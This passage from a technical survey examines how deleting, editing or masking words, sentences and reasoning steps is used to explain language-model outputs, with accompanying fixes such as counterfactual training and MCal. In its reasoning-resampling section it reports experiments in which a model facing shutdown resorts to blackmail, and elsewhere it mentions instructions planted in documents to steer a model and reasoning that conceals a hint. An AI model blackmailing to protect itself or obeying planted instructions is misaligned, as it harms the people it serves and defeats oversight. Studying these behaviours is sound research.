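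Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human edits of short texts. Matching also has an advantage on LIBERTy, because it picks from texts produced by the same process as the correct answers. The two benchmarks also define the correct change differently. An editor who changes only "woman" to "man" can measure the effect of the word, but can't know how the person's work history would have differed.

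*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) goes further by generating counterfactuals that cover many combinations of concepts and using them to infer how the model connects those concepts to its prediction.

### Edits that change more than the intended meaning

Even the edit to the restaurant review changes two things, because "but" has to become "and" once the waiter is friendly. The classifier may respond to "but" as a sign of criticism, and the score for the service would then include the effect of changing that word.

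*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for superficial cues that text classifiers rely on, gives an example that changes several words at once. The target was a contrast between absolute words such as "always" and "never". In a pair of contradictory sentences, a language model removed two instances of "all" from one and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the other with "cannot" and "unknown". This removed four related cues while preserving the contradiction. Such an edit is useful for testing whether the classifier needs these cues, but a change in its prediction couldn't be attributed to any one of the four.

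Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that the problem affects every edit, because changing the meaning of a text always changes its wording too. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the chat model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

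One proposal is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. Matching the size matters because Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one question about patient care more often as paraphrases changed more of the text, with the rate rising from 6% to 14%. With this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests on an existing medical dataset were significant. All five involved adding expressive language, and none involved gender.

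The comparison can still detect real effects. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the model's answer because the log-odds were usually far from zero, so counting changed answers would have made the effect look negligible. A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect, because paraphrases can alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter, and the medical datasets were small.

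The same check would help with a single attribution. Suppose that changing "You are a woman" to "You are a man" reduces the similarity between the new answer and the original from 1 to 0.80, but changing it to "You are female" reduces it to 0.85. Most of the drop could then be a reaction to rewording. That reaction is part of the answer if the user asked about the exact word "woman", but it's noise if they asked about gender. A score based on a single pair of words can't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of gender.

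## Removing sentences, passages and reasoning steps

Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text. It also suits chat models with long inputs, because users often want to know which passage, rather than which word, led to an answer. But the remaining sentences may depend on the deleted one for their meaning, so the altered text can still mislead the model.

### A pronoun without its antecedent

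Suppose a chat model receives three sentences and the question "Who teaches on Fridays?"

1. Ruth runs the clinic in Leeds.
2. Mary runs the clinic in York.
3. She also teaches on Fridays.

The model answers "Mary", the last person named before "she". The table gives invented probabilities of that answer and the leave-one-out scores, first for this text and then for a version whose third sentence begins with "Mary" instead of "She".

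| Sentence deleted | Probability with "She" | Score | Probability with "Mary" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | 0.97 | |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Sentence 2 of the original text gets the highest score even though it doesn't mention teaching. Deleting it makes "she" refer to Ruth, so the model confidently gives the wrong name. The score correctly shows that the name came from sentence 2, but a reader looking for evidence that Mary teaches needs sentence 3. The altered text is still ordinary English, as it is when deleting "not" reverses an instruction.

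Arguments and instructions can break in the same way. Deleting "The following claims are false" makes a list of errors read as a list of facts, and deleting a recipe's instructions for making a sauce may leave the next step referring to a sauce the cook hasn't been told to make.

Sentence scores are also coarser than word scores. The sentence "The acting is superb but the script is dreadful" gets a single score, which may be near zero because the praise and the criticism cancel out.

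### Sentence-based explanations of classifiers

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, measured how far deleting words or sentences moves a text away from ordinary text. From each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they deleted either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They compared BERT's vectors for the original and altered passages using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. The distance was 8.6 for word deletion and 4.1 for sentence deletion. Some distance is appropriate because the altered passages have lost content.

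In a second test, they trained a program to tell the vectors of original texts from those of texts that had lost five words or one sentence. For sentences, its accuracy was close to chance with most of the language models, but it could still recognise many altered texts with RoBERTa. Deleting a sentence was harder to detect than deleting five words, even though sentences in the Wikipedia passages averaged about 27 words.

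Larger units also reduce the number of possible subsets. A 138-word passage has more than 10⁴¹ subsets of words, while a five-sentence passage has only 32 subsets of sentences. Rychener and colleagues' method, GUTEK, starts with the alterations that delete the fewest sentences and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. They tested it on two classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a question, and counted the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. The table shows the overlap between the chosen and correct sentences, where 100 is a perfect match. LIME scores individual words, so they added up its word scores in each sentence.

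| Method | Altered texts | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

For a typical passage, LIME had fewer altered texts than words to score, so much of its disadvantage may come from too little data. GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 altered texts on a smaller sample, which suggests that more data wouldn't eliminate this disadvantage. But GUTEK uses larger units and also makes smaller changes to each text, so the test can't show how much of the improvement comes from the larger units.

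Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may work better than sentences for tweets, and that paragraphs may work better for long documents whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied sentence deletion to the documents that a chat model receives along with a question. They wanted to find the sentences that caused the model to write a statement, which aren't always the ones that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence is a cause but not support. Their method works as follows:

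1. Split the documents into $d$ sentences and record the model's answer.
2. Draw $n$ random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, delete the other sentences and compute the probability that the model would write exactly the original answer.
4. Convert each probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit.
5. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and use the weights as attributions.

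Let $z_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if subset $j$ contains sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g(z^{(j)})$ be the log-odds of the answer for that subset. Up to a constant factor, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g(z^{(j)}) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i^{(j)}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

The first term is LIME's regression without the distance weights. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty lets the regression fit more weights than there are runs, provided few sentences matter. One example about the weather in Antarctica used 32 runs for 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

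An average subset in that example lacks 49 sentences, so broken references are common. If a sentence makes sense only with the one before it, half of the subsets that keep it will lack the earlier sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders as an alternative to deletion.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on answers and summaries from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. It measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Both measures rely on deleting sentences, so they can't show whether deletion itself distorts the scores.

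In a more independent test, the researchers hid instructions in the documents to make the model give the answer an attacker wanted. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is a relatively easy case, since the rest of the document would seldom lead the model to that answer.

To explain one statement in a long answer, ContextCite deletes source sentences and computes the statement's probability, keeping the earlier part of the answer in place. Suppose an answer begins "Mary runs the York clinic" and continues "Mary teaches on Fridays". The model can copy the name from the first sentence of its answer, so the source sentence that introduced Mary may get almost no credit for the second statement.

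### Repeated and remembered facts

Repetition lowers the scores of individual sentences. Suppose $k$ sentences state the same fact, and any one of them raises the log-odds of the answer by 8. With two or more copies, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. A linear fit to all subsets, without the penalty, gives each copy

$$\frac{8}{2^{k-1}},$$

because a copy has an effect only when all the others are missing. That is 4 for two copies and 0.5 for five. The Shapley value would be $8/k$, or 1.6 for five copies. The penalty in ContextCite reduces small weights further and may set them to zero.

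A model can still use a fact it learned in training after the passage stating that fact is deleted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that attribution methods, including ContextCite, gave different scores to a passage depending on whether the model already knew its content. A low score can correctly indicate that deleting the passage would barely change the answer, even when the passage is relevant and supports that answer.

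*Cited but Unused* (2026) found that attribution scores did poorly at identifying where the claims in an answer came from. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 runs had an AUROC of 0.507 and leave-one-out had 0.541, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Removing a passage often had little effect because the model could produce the same claim from other passages or from memory.

Long inputs also make the scores less stable. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) ran ContextCite on 69 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly from six-page documents, first with 64 runs and then with 128. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.46. The two lists of the top three text blocks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.38, so they typically shared one or two blocks. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents. The median conversation had 77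 sentences, so 64 runs provided too little data to determine every weight separately.

Having fewer runs than sentences isn't always a problem, as the Antarctica example shows. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that linear models of this kind often predict the effects of deletion well. Users can check this for their own text by comparing the linear model's predictions with the language model's outputs on new subsets.

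### When the answer changes anyway

ContextCite avoids random variation by scoring a fixed answer, but this requires access to the model's token probabilities. If a chat service returns only text, an explanation method has to compare newly generated answers, which can differ even when the prompt stays the same.

Suppose a method measures how similar each new answer is to the original. If repeating the full prompt gives an average similarity of 0.85, and deleting one sentence gives 0.83, the deletion accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.17 drop from a perfect match.

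Detecting such a small effect takes many runs. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of

$$0.08\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For an effect of 0.02 to be twice the standard error, $n$ must be 128, which means 256 runs in total for one sentence. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the answers vary less, but the scores then describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

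Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain a chat model's responses without querying it for each explanation. They train a second model to distinguish the chat model's real prompt–response pairs from mismatched ones, then use it to train a third model that picks out influential prompt sentences. Removing sentences is still a problem during training, because the shortened prompts can be unlike the data the second model has seen. They therefore sometimes send shortened prompts to the chat model and train on its responses. They describe their results as observational, so a selected sentence didn't necessarily cause the response.

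### Shapley values with random answers

Random answers also affect the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive. *llmSHAP* works out which ones survive:

| Method | Scores add up to the total | Equal contributions get equal scores | No contribution gets zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
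| Shapley value within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Two features, A and B, are enough to show why the sum fails. The output for A alone has a weight of +½ in A's score and −½ in B's score, so the two terms cancel if the output is fixed. If the output is 0.60 in one run and 0.50 in the next, the terms leave an error of 0.05 in the sum.

The other two guarantees are weaker than they appear in the table, because they apply only if the measured outputs are exactly equal. A sentence may have no effect on the model's typical behaviour, but the answers with and without it will still differ by chance, so its score won't be zero. Storing one answer per subset doesn't solve this, because the subsets with and without the sentence still get separate random answers. Scores computed from the stored answers can therefore add up exactly and still be mostly noise.

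*llmSHAP* warns that stored answers can also make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise, but the attributions still don't add up to the required total if every comparison uses a new average. Storing one average per subset would solve both problems but would require more runs.

Even with ten features and one answer at a time, the method needs 10,240 runs if it generates a new answer for every comparison, or 1,024 if it stores and reuses answers. A sliding window, which computes Shapley values among three neighbouring features while keeping all the others, needs at most 64. In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini suggested diagnoses from lists of four to ten symptoms. Scores from stored answers agreed most consistently with scores from new answers, while agreement for leave-one-out fluctuated. The scores from new answers, used as the standard, also varied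 randomly.

### Editing a reasoning step by hand

Reasoning models write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Deleting a step to measure its importance can mislead, because later steps may repeat it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared deleting single steps, replacing them with filler, paraphrasing them and averaging their content with the surrounding context. The four treatments produced highly correlated outcomes. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the right answer from the remaining steps.

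Cutting off the reasoning can cause the opposite error, overstating how much its content matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Truncating its reasoning changed many decisions, but tests with neutral filler showed that part of the change came from disrupting the expected format. Restoring the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back towards the model's usual ones, so the content did matter, though less than truncation suggested.

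### Letting the model write a different step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, have the model replace a step itself. They keep everything before sentence $S_i$, let the model continue 100 times from that point, and select the continuations whose new sentence $T_i$ has a different meaning. A sentence counts as different if its vector's cosine similarity to the original is below the median for all sentence pairs. The importance of $S_i$ is the KL divergence between the final answers with and without it:

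$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it continues from a different sentence.

The experiment used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence comes to about 14,400 continuations per chain.

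For comparison, they also interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. Calculations seemed most important under this test, whereas resampling gave higher scores to sentences that made plans or expressed doubt. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers did not, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

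Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to single sentences and measured the effect on later ones. They acknowledge that this forces the model to process out-of-distribution information. The effects measured this way had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains.

### Resampled and handwritten steps

A resampled step is more typical of the model because the model wrote it in response to the same preceding text. The model also generates the later steps again, so they can't refer to something that is no longer there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call such a change on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text. They call a sentence off-policy if it is handwritten or copied from another context.

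They compared inserting off-policy sentences with inserting resampled ones, in scenarios where a company's AI system learns that it will be shut down and could respond with blackmail or whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while resampled ones reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100%. The table shows how often an insertion had no visible effect on the text immediately after it, including in a separate test on maths problems.

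| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In maths, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. What the sentences say may also explain part of the difference in the other scenarios. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" is a response to a particular plan, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere.

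### Which question resampling answers

Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model having written this step rather than another it might have written. It doesn't measure whether the answer requires the step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model reaches the correct answer whichever step it resumes from, every step gets an importance score of zero, even those the calculation requires.

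Input marginalization had a similar problem with predictable words, because BERT kept restoring them. Selecting only continuations in which the new step differs in meaning from the original avoids this. But if the model writes an equivalent step 95% of the time, only about five of 100 continuations remain, and those are unusual for the model.

The model may also restore the idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before the idea stops reappearing, and compute a second importance score using only continuations in which it never appears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling in all four models tested, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Statements that formed a plan had higher importance, which may be partly due to this selection, since a continuation in which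 no blackmail plan appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival.

The main practical limit on resampling is the compute it requires. In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues therefore generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a CV and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions. For one CV, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. This method measures the typical effect of a kind of sentence but can't reliably explain a single chain.

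Resampling also shows why removing part of a prompt is harder with reasoning models. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Deleting a hint but keeping the reasoning it influenced would therefore underestimate the hint's effect.

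## Training or calibrating the model to handle missing words

Developers can prepare the model for altered text instead of making the text more familiar to the model. Further training can teach the model what to predict when words are missing. If retraining isn't practical, a small correction to the model's outputs may be enough.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues proposed counterfactual training because they believe that attributions are misleading when they depend on outputs the model never learned from data. It changes ordinary fine-tuning as follows:

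1. Copy every text in a training batch.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
3. Choose that share of tokens at random and remove the rest with the removal rule that the explanations will use.
4. Give each copy the label of its original, and train on the originals and copies together.

The tokens are random because choosing them with a real explanation method could take thousands of runs of the model for every text.

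Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Hase and colleagues also trained ten copies of BERT on SNLI for each of four removal rules, leaving out sampled substitutes because they were too slow. With random tokens removed from the test texts, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained normally.

Counterfactual training also nearly eliminated the differences between removal rules. The main exception was a 2.23-point gap between attention masking and zero vectors when 80% of tokens were missing. For models trained this way, Hase and colleagues accept deletion as well as attention masking and the mask token.

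The copies always lack at least half their tokens, so the model never trains on texts with only one word missing, like those used in leave-one-out. It probably handles such texts well, since they lie between the complete texts and the copies. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that models with different seeds now give similar attributions. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the seed no longer has an influence, and they leave the question to future work.

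### Why worse scores can be more informative

Counterfactual training made many explanations look worse. The table shows results for random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Scores are in percentage points of confidence, and lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
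|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

On SNLI, random search found fragments that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the complete text did. For the counterfactual-trained model, even the best fragments lowered confidence by 15.38 points on average. Hase and colleagues explain that good scores are easier to find when altered texts are out-of-distribution, because some set of words will push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

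Suppose an ordinary model wrongly assigns high confidence to its predictions on 1% of fragments. A search through 500 fragments will find about five such mistakes, any of which gives an excellent sufficiency score. If the model has learned to assign low confidence to fragments, the search has to find words that actually support the prediction. The second model's score is worse but more informative about the words.

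The lower comprehensiveness has another possible explanation. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", an ordinary model can learn to rely on "wonderful" alone. Counterfactual training often hides one of the two, so the model has to learn to use either. Removing "wonderful" then has less effect because the model depends on it less. The scores alone can't show how much of the change comes from better outputs on altered texts and how much from a change in how the model processes complete ones.

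### What a model learns from random removals

Giving a fragment the original text's label can be reasonable even when the fragment no longer supports that label. The same fragment can come from many texts, so the model is trained towards the single output that best fits all their labels.

Suppose "The film is not [MASK]" comes from 100 training reviews, 30 of them positive. If the model gives "positive" a probability of $q$, the average log-probability of the correct label is

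$$0.3 \ln q + 0.7 \ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.3/q = 0.7/(1-q)$, so the best output is $q = 0.3$. Training therefore pushes the model to output the probability of each label given the visible words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the model's best possible output for every subset $S$ of words is $P(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the visible words $x_S$. This holds if $S$ is chosen at random, independently of the text and the label. They split the training objective into one term per subset and show that this output maximises each term.

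The connection with conditional sampling follows from the rules of probability. If $u$ stands for the possible missing words,

$$P(y \mid x_S) = \sum_u P(u \mid x_S)\,P(y \mid x_S, u).$$

Conditional sampling estimates the right-hand side, using a language model for the first factor and the classifier for the second. A model trained on random removals estimates the left-hand side directly in a single run. The two estimates agree exactly only if the language model and both classifiers have learned the correct probabilities.

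The trained model therefore has the same disputed property as conditional sampling. In the "San Francisco" example, "Francisco" would get credit even if the label depended only on "San".

The proof doesn't fully cover deletion, because it requires a mask symbol that can't occur as an ordinary feature. With deletion, "The film is bad" can be a complete negative review or what remains of the positive "The film is not bad". The two inputs are identical, so training on the remnants can also affect the model's prediction for the complete review. A mask token avoids this by marking where a word was removed.

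The proof applies to the best possible model, which real training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues tested how close training comes on three artificial datasets with 11 features, training a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets. A single model trained on random removals had an AUROC only 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models. Most texts have far more subsets of words, so we can't tell from these results how close a text model would come.

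### Fine-tuning a language model on incomplete contexts

Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, used the same idea to explain which earlier words led a language model to its next word. They look for the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model still predicts that word. They start with only the most recent token and repeatedly add the token that most increases the predicted word's probability, until the model ranks the predicted word first.

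Explanation methods that omit most of the words need a model that predicts sensibly from very incomplete contexts, which ordinary GPT-2 doesn't do. When the only visible token was "the", in any position but the first, the model's top prediction for the next word was another "the". Fine-tuning on contexts with missing words removed this behaviour.

In a smaller experiment with a known answer, models read 17 random binary digits and predicted which digit was in the majority. If a model sees only a single 1, the probability that 1 is in the majority is only about 0.60. A model with ordinary training ignored this uncertainty when digits were missing, although it did just as well on complete strings as a model trained with missing digits.

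Keeping each token with a probability of one half doesn't work for long texts. With GPT-2's 1,024-token inputs, nearly every sample would contain about half the tokens, and the chance of fewer than ten would be below $10^{-284}$. Vafa and colleagues therefore used complete contexts half the time. For the rest, they picked the number of visible tokens uniformly at random, then chose which tokens to show. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) took 15 hours on one GPU.

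Fine-tuning didn't harm GPT-2's ordinary predictions. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues attribute the improvement to the test data being closer to the fine-tuning data than to GPT-2's original training data.

Fine-tuning changed the explanations considerably. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, an irrelevant aside about a dream follows, and the model has to name the capital. Across such prompts, the average explanation had 13.1 tokens for the original GPT-2 and 7.1 for the fine-tuned version, and the share of explanations with no tokens from the aside rose from 30% to 43%. The original model may have needed more tokens only because it handled short contexts badly. But the explanations describe different models, so the shorter ones don't necessarily describe the original more accurately.

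### A separate evaluator

Jethani and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a second one, EVAL-X, to predict the label from random subsets of the features. They designed it to catch explanations that reveal the answer through which features they select rather than what those features contain.

Developers can train two networks together, a selector that chooses the important features and a predictor that classifies the input from those features alone. Because the selector sees the whole input, it can work out the answer and encode it in its choice of features. For example, a text selector could keep a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. The predictor would learn this code and classify the reviews correctly, even though neither punctuation mark explains why a review is positive or negative.

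In a test on handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel of each image, because its choice of pixel encoded the digit. EVAL-X was trained with pixels removed at random and hadn't learned this code, so it was right only 11.4% of the time with the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining a model on the selected pixels, as Hooker and colleagues do, could have taught it the code.

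EVAL-X shows whether the chosen features contain information about the label, not whether the deployed model uses them. If a classifier relies on "10/10" and ignores the praise in a review, EVAL-X can still rate the praise highly. Hase and colleagues criticise it for this reason. Jethani and colleagues' experiments used artificial data, images of digits, and chest X-rays, but not text.

### Making the deployed model measurable

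Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, argue that explanations should be tested on the same model that people use. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share, from 0% to 100%, of each text in the other half. This covers small removals, which Hase and colleagues' copies leave out.

Training RoBERTa to handle missing words did not reduce its accuracy on complete texts in tests on 16 datasets. The training took about twice as many epochs, or passes through the data. On two artificial question-answering datasets, up to three of five training runs of the larger RoBERTa were unstable.

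One check used texts with every token masked. Only the length of the text remains, so a model that handles masking properly should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. Models did so after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning.

Madsen and colleagues tested partly masked texts by comparing the model's internal representations of them with those of masked validation data. Masked texts consistently passed this test only after masked fine-tuning. A pass means the test found no sign of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions are correct.

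On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 51.6 for faithfulness and integrated gradients scored 31.8, using versions of both that distinguish words supporting a prediction from words opposing it. The measure compares the drop in accuracy from masking the top-scored words with the drop from masking random ones. It may favour leave-one-out, which also masks words. Madsen and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for ordinary models because they consider the measure invalid for those models. Their claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful therefore rests mainly on theory.

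Masked fine-tuning relies on what BERT-like models learned about mask tokens in pretraining, so it doesn't carry over directly to chat models. Madsen and colleagues suggest it might be enough to tell a chat model that "[REDACTED]" marks missing content. This would require no training, but the model might still respond to the marker in unwanted ways.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper solution, MCal, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects its logits. Logits are the raw scores for each class before the model converts them into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of $m$ logits, the corrected list is

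$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants. For a question with four possible answers, that makes only 20 numbers to fit.

The data for fitting are pairs of an original text $x$ and an altered version $x'$. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the model's answer to the original and $z(x')$ its logits for the altered version. MCal chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

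$$-\ln\,\text{softmax}\big(Wz(x') + b\big)_{\hat y(x)}.$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The loss requires no human labels and is small when the corrected prediction for the altered text gives a high probability to the original answer.

The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. But the best correction of this form may still be poor, and a minimum may not exist. For example, Sridhar and colleagues also fit a correction for unaltered texts, using the model's own top answer as the target. Multiplying all the logits by a larger number then always reduces the loss, so the fit keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty without reaching a minimum.

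At the minimum, the constants in $b$ make the average corrected probability of each class on altered texts equal to the share of original texts that the model assigned to that class. The ideal guesser in the discussion of missingness bias, the shift in predictions caused by the way features are removed, also had this property. Individual predictions can still be wrong when the averages match.

In a simplified case with two classes, suppose the log-odds of "positive" are 1.5 for a complete review, −2 when a placeholder covers "good" and 0 when it covers "film". Each word's score is the drop in log-odds when it is covered, so "good" scores 3.5 and "film" scores 1.5. If the placeholder itself lowers the log-odds by 1, the correction adds 1 to both altered outputs, which reduces the scores to 2.5 and 0.5. "Film" now seems less important, but "good" still ranks first. With more than two classes,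 or when different numbers of words are missing, the correction can also change the ranking.

### MCal on medical questions

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced 0% to 90% of the words with "UNKWORDS" and fitted a separate correction for each removal rate. They compared MCal with dropping tokens, attention masking, and fine-tuning the model on questions in which each token had a 50% chance of being removed.

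Fine-tuning left a missingness bias of 0.170 nats on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, not far below the 0.19 nats for a shift from 50/50 to 80/20. On brain scans, it left only 0.0007 nats. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often left less bias than fine-tuning across all eight datasets of images, text and tables, while replacement methods gave inconsistent results.

The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because MCal had a separate correction for each removal rate while one fine-tuned model had to handle them all. With a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than fine-tuning. In longer training runs on tabular data, fine-tuning sometimes beat MCal. The results support using separate corrections, but they don't show that correcting the outputs is better in general than training the model.

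Reducing missingness bias doesn't necessarily improve attributions, and the main test of attribution quality used brain scans. For text, Sridhar and colleagues give a MedQA example with GPT-4o mini. The correction raised the LIME scores of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" and lowered the score of "suprapubic", which describes a location. The new scores look more medically sensible, but this is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Sridhar and colleagues call for expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

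MCal also needs access to logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Is it still the deployed model?

One objection to all these methods is that they explain something other than the model in use.

| Method | What learns to handle missing words | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training | The classifier | The retrained classifier |
| Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning | The language model | The fine-tuned language model |
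| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator | How well the visible words predict the label |
| Masked fine-tuning | The classifier | The fine-tuned classifier |
| MCal | A correction to the logits | The original model plus the correction |

After counterfactual training or masked fine-tuning, it is best to deploy the retrained model, so that the explanation describes the model people use. The loss of accuracy was small or absent. This works for developers who plan ahead, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why an existing model rejected someone last year, because a retrained copy may have relied on different words.

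MCal's correction can count as part of the removal rule that every perturbation-based explanation already relies on. The correction is small enough to publish with the explanation, and the model's outputs on complete texts can stay unchanged. But if users submit texts with missing words, they receive the uncorrected outputs, so the explanation should cover those instead.

### Can the correction hide a decisive word?

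MCal is meant to reproduce the original prediction even when the words that determined it have been removed. If it always succeeded, removing a word would never change the output, and every attribution would be zero.

MCal's correction uses only the logits. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, half of them toxic because of a single insult, about 750 contain no insult after half the words are removed. If the classifier gives those 750 the same logits, MCal must give them the same output. A third of them were originally toxic, so the best output is a toxicity probability of one third.

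Removing the insult therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0.33 instead of to 0, so the insult's score falls from 1 to 0.67. With a 10% chance of removal, about 50 of the 550 comments without a visible insult were originally toxic, so the corrected output is 0.09 and the score is 0.91. The correction reduces the effect of a decisive word more when many other words are also missing.

This reduction is a fault if the user wants to know how the classifier would treat the comment without the insult. If the missing word is unknown, 0.33 is the right output.

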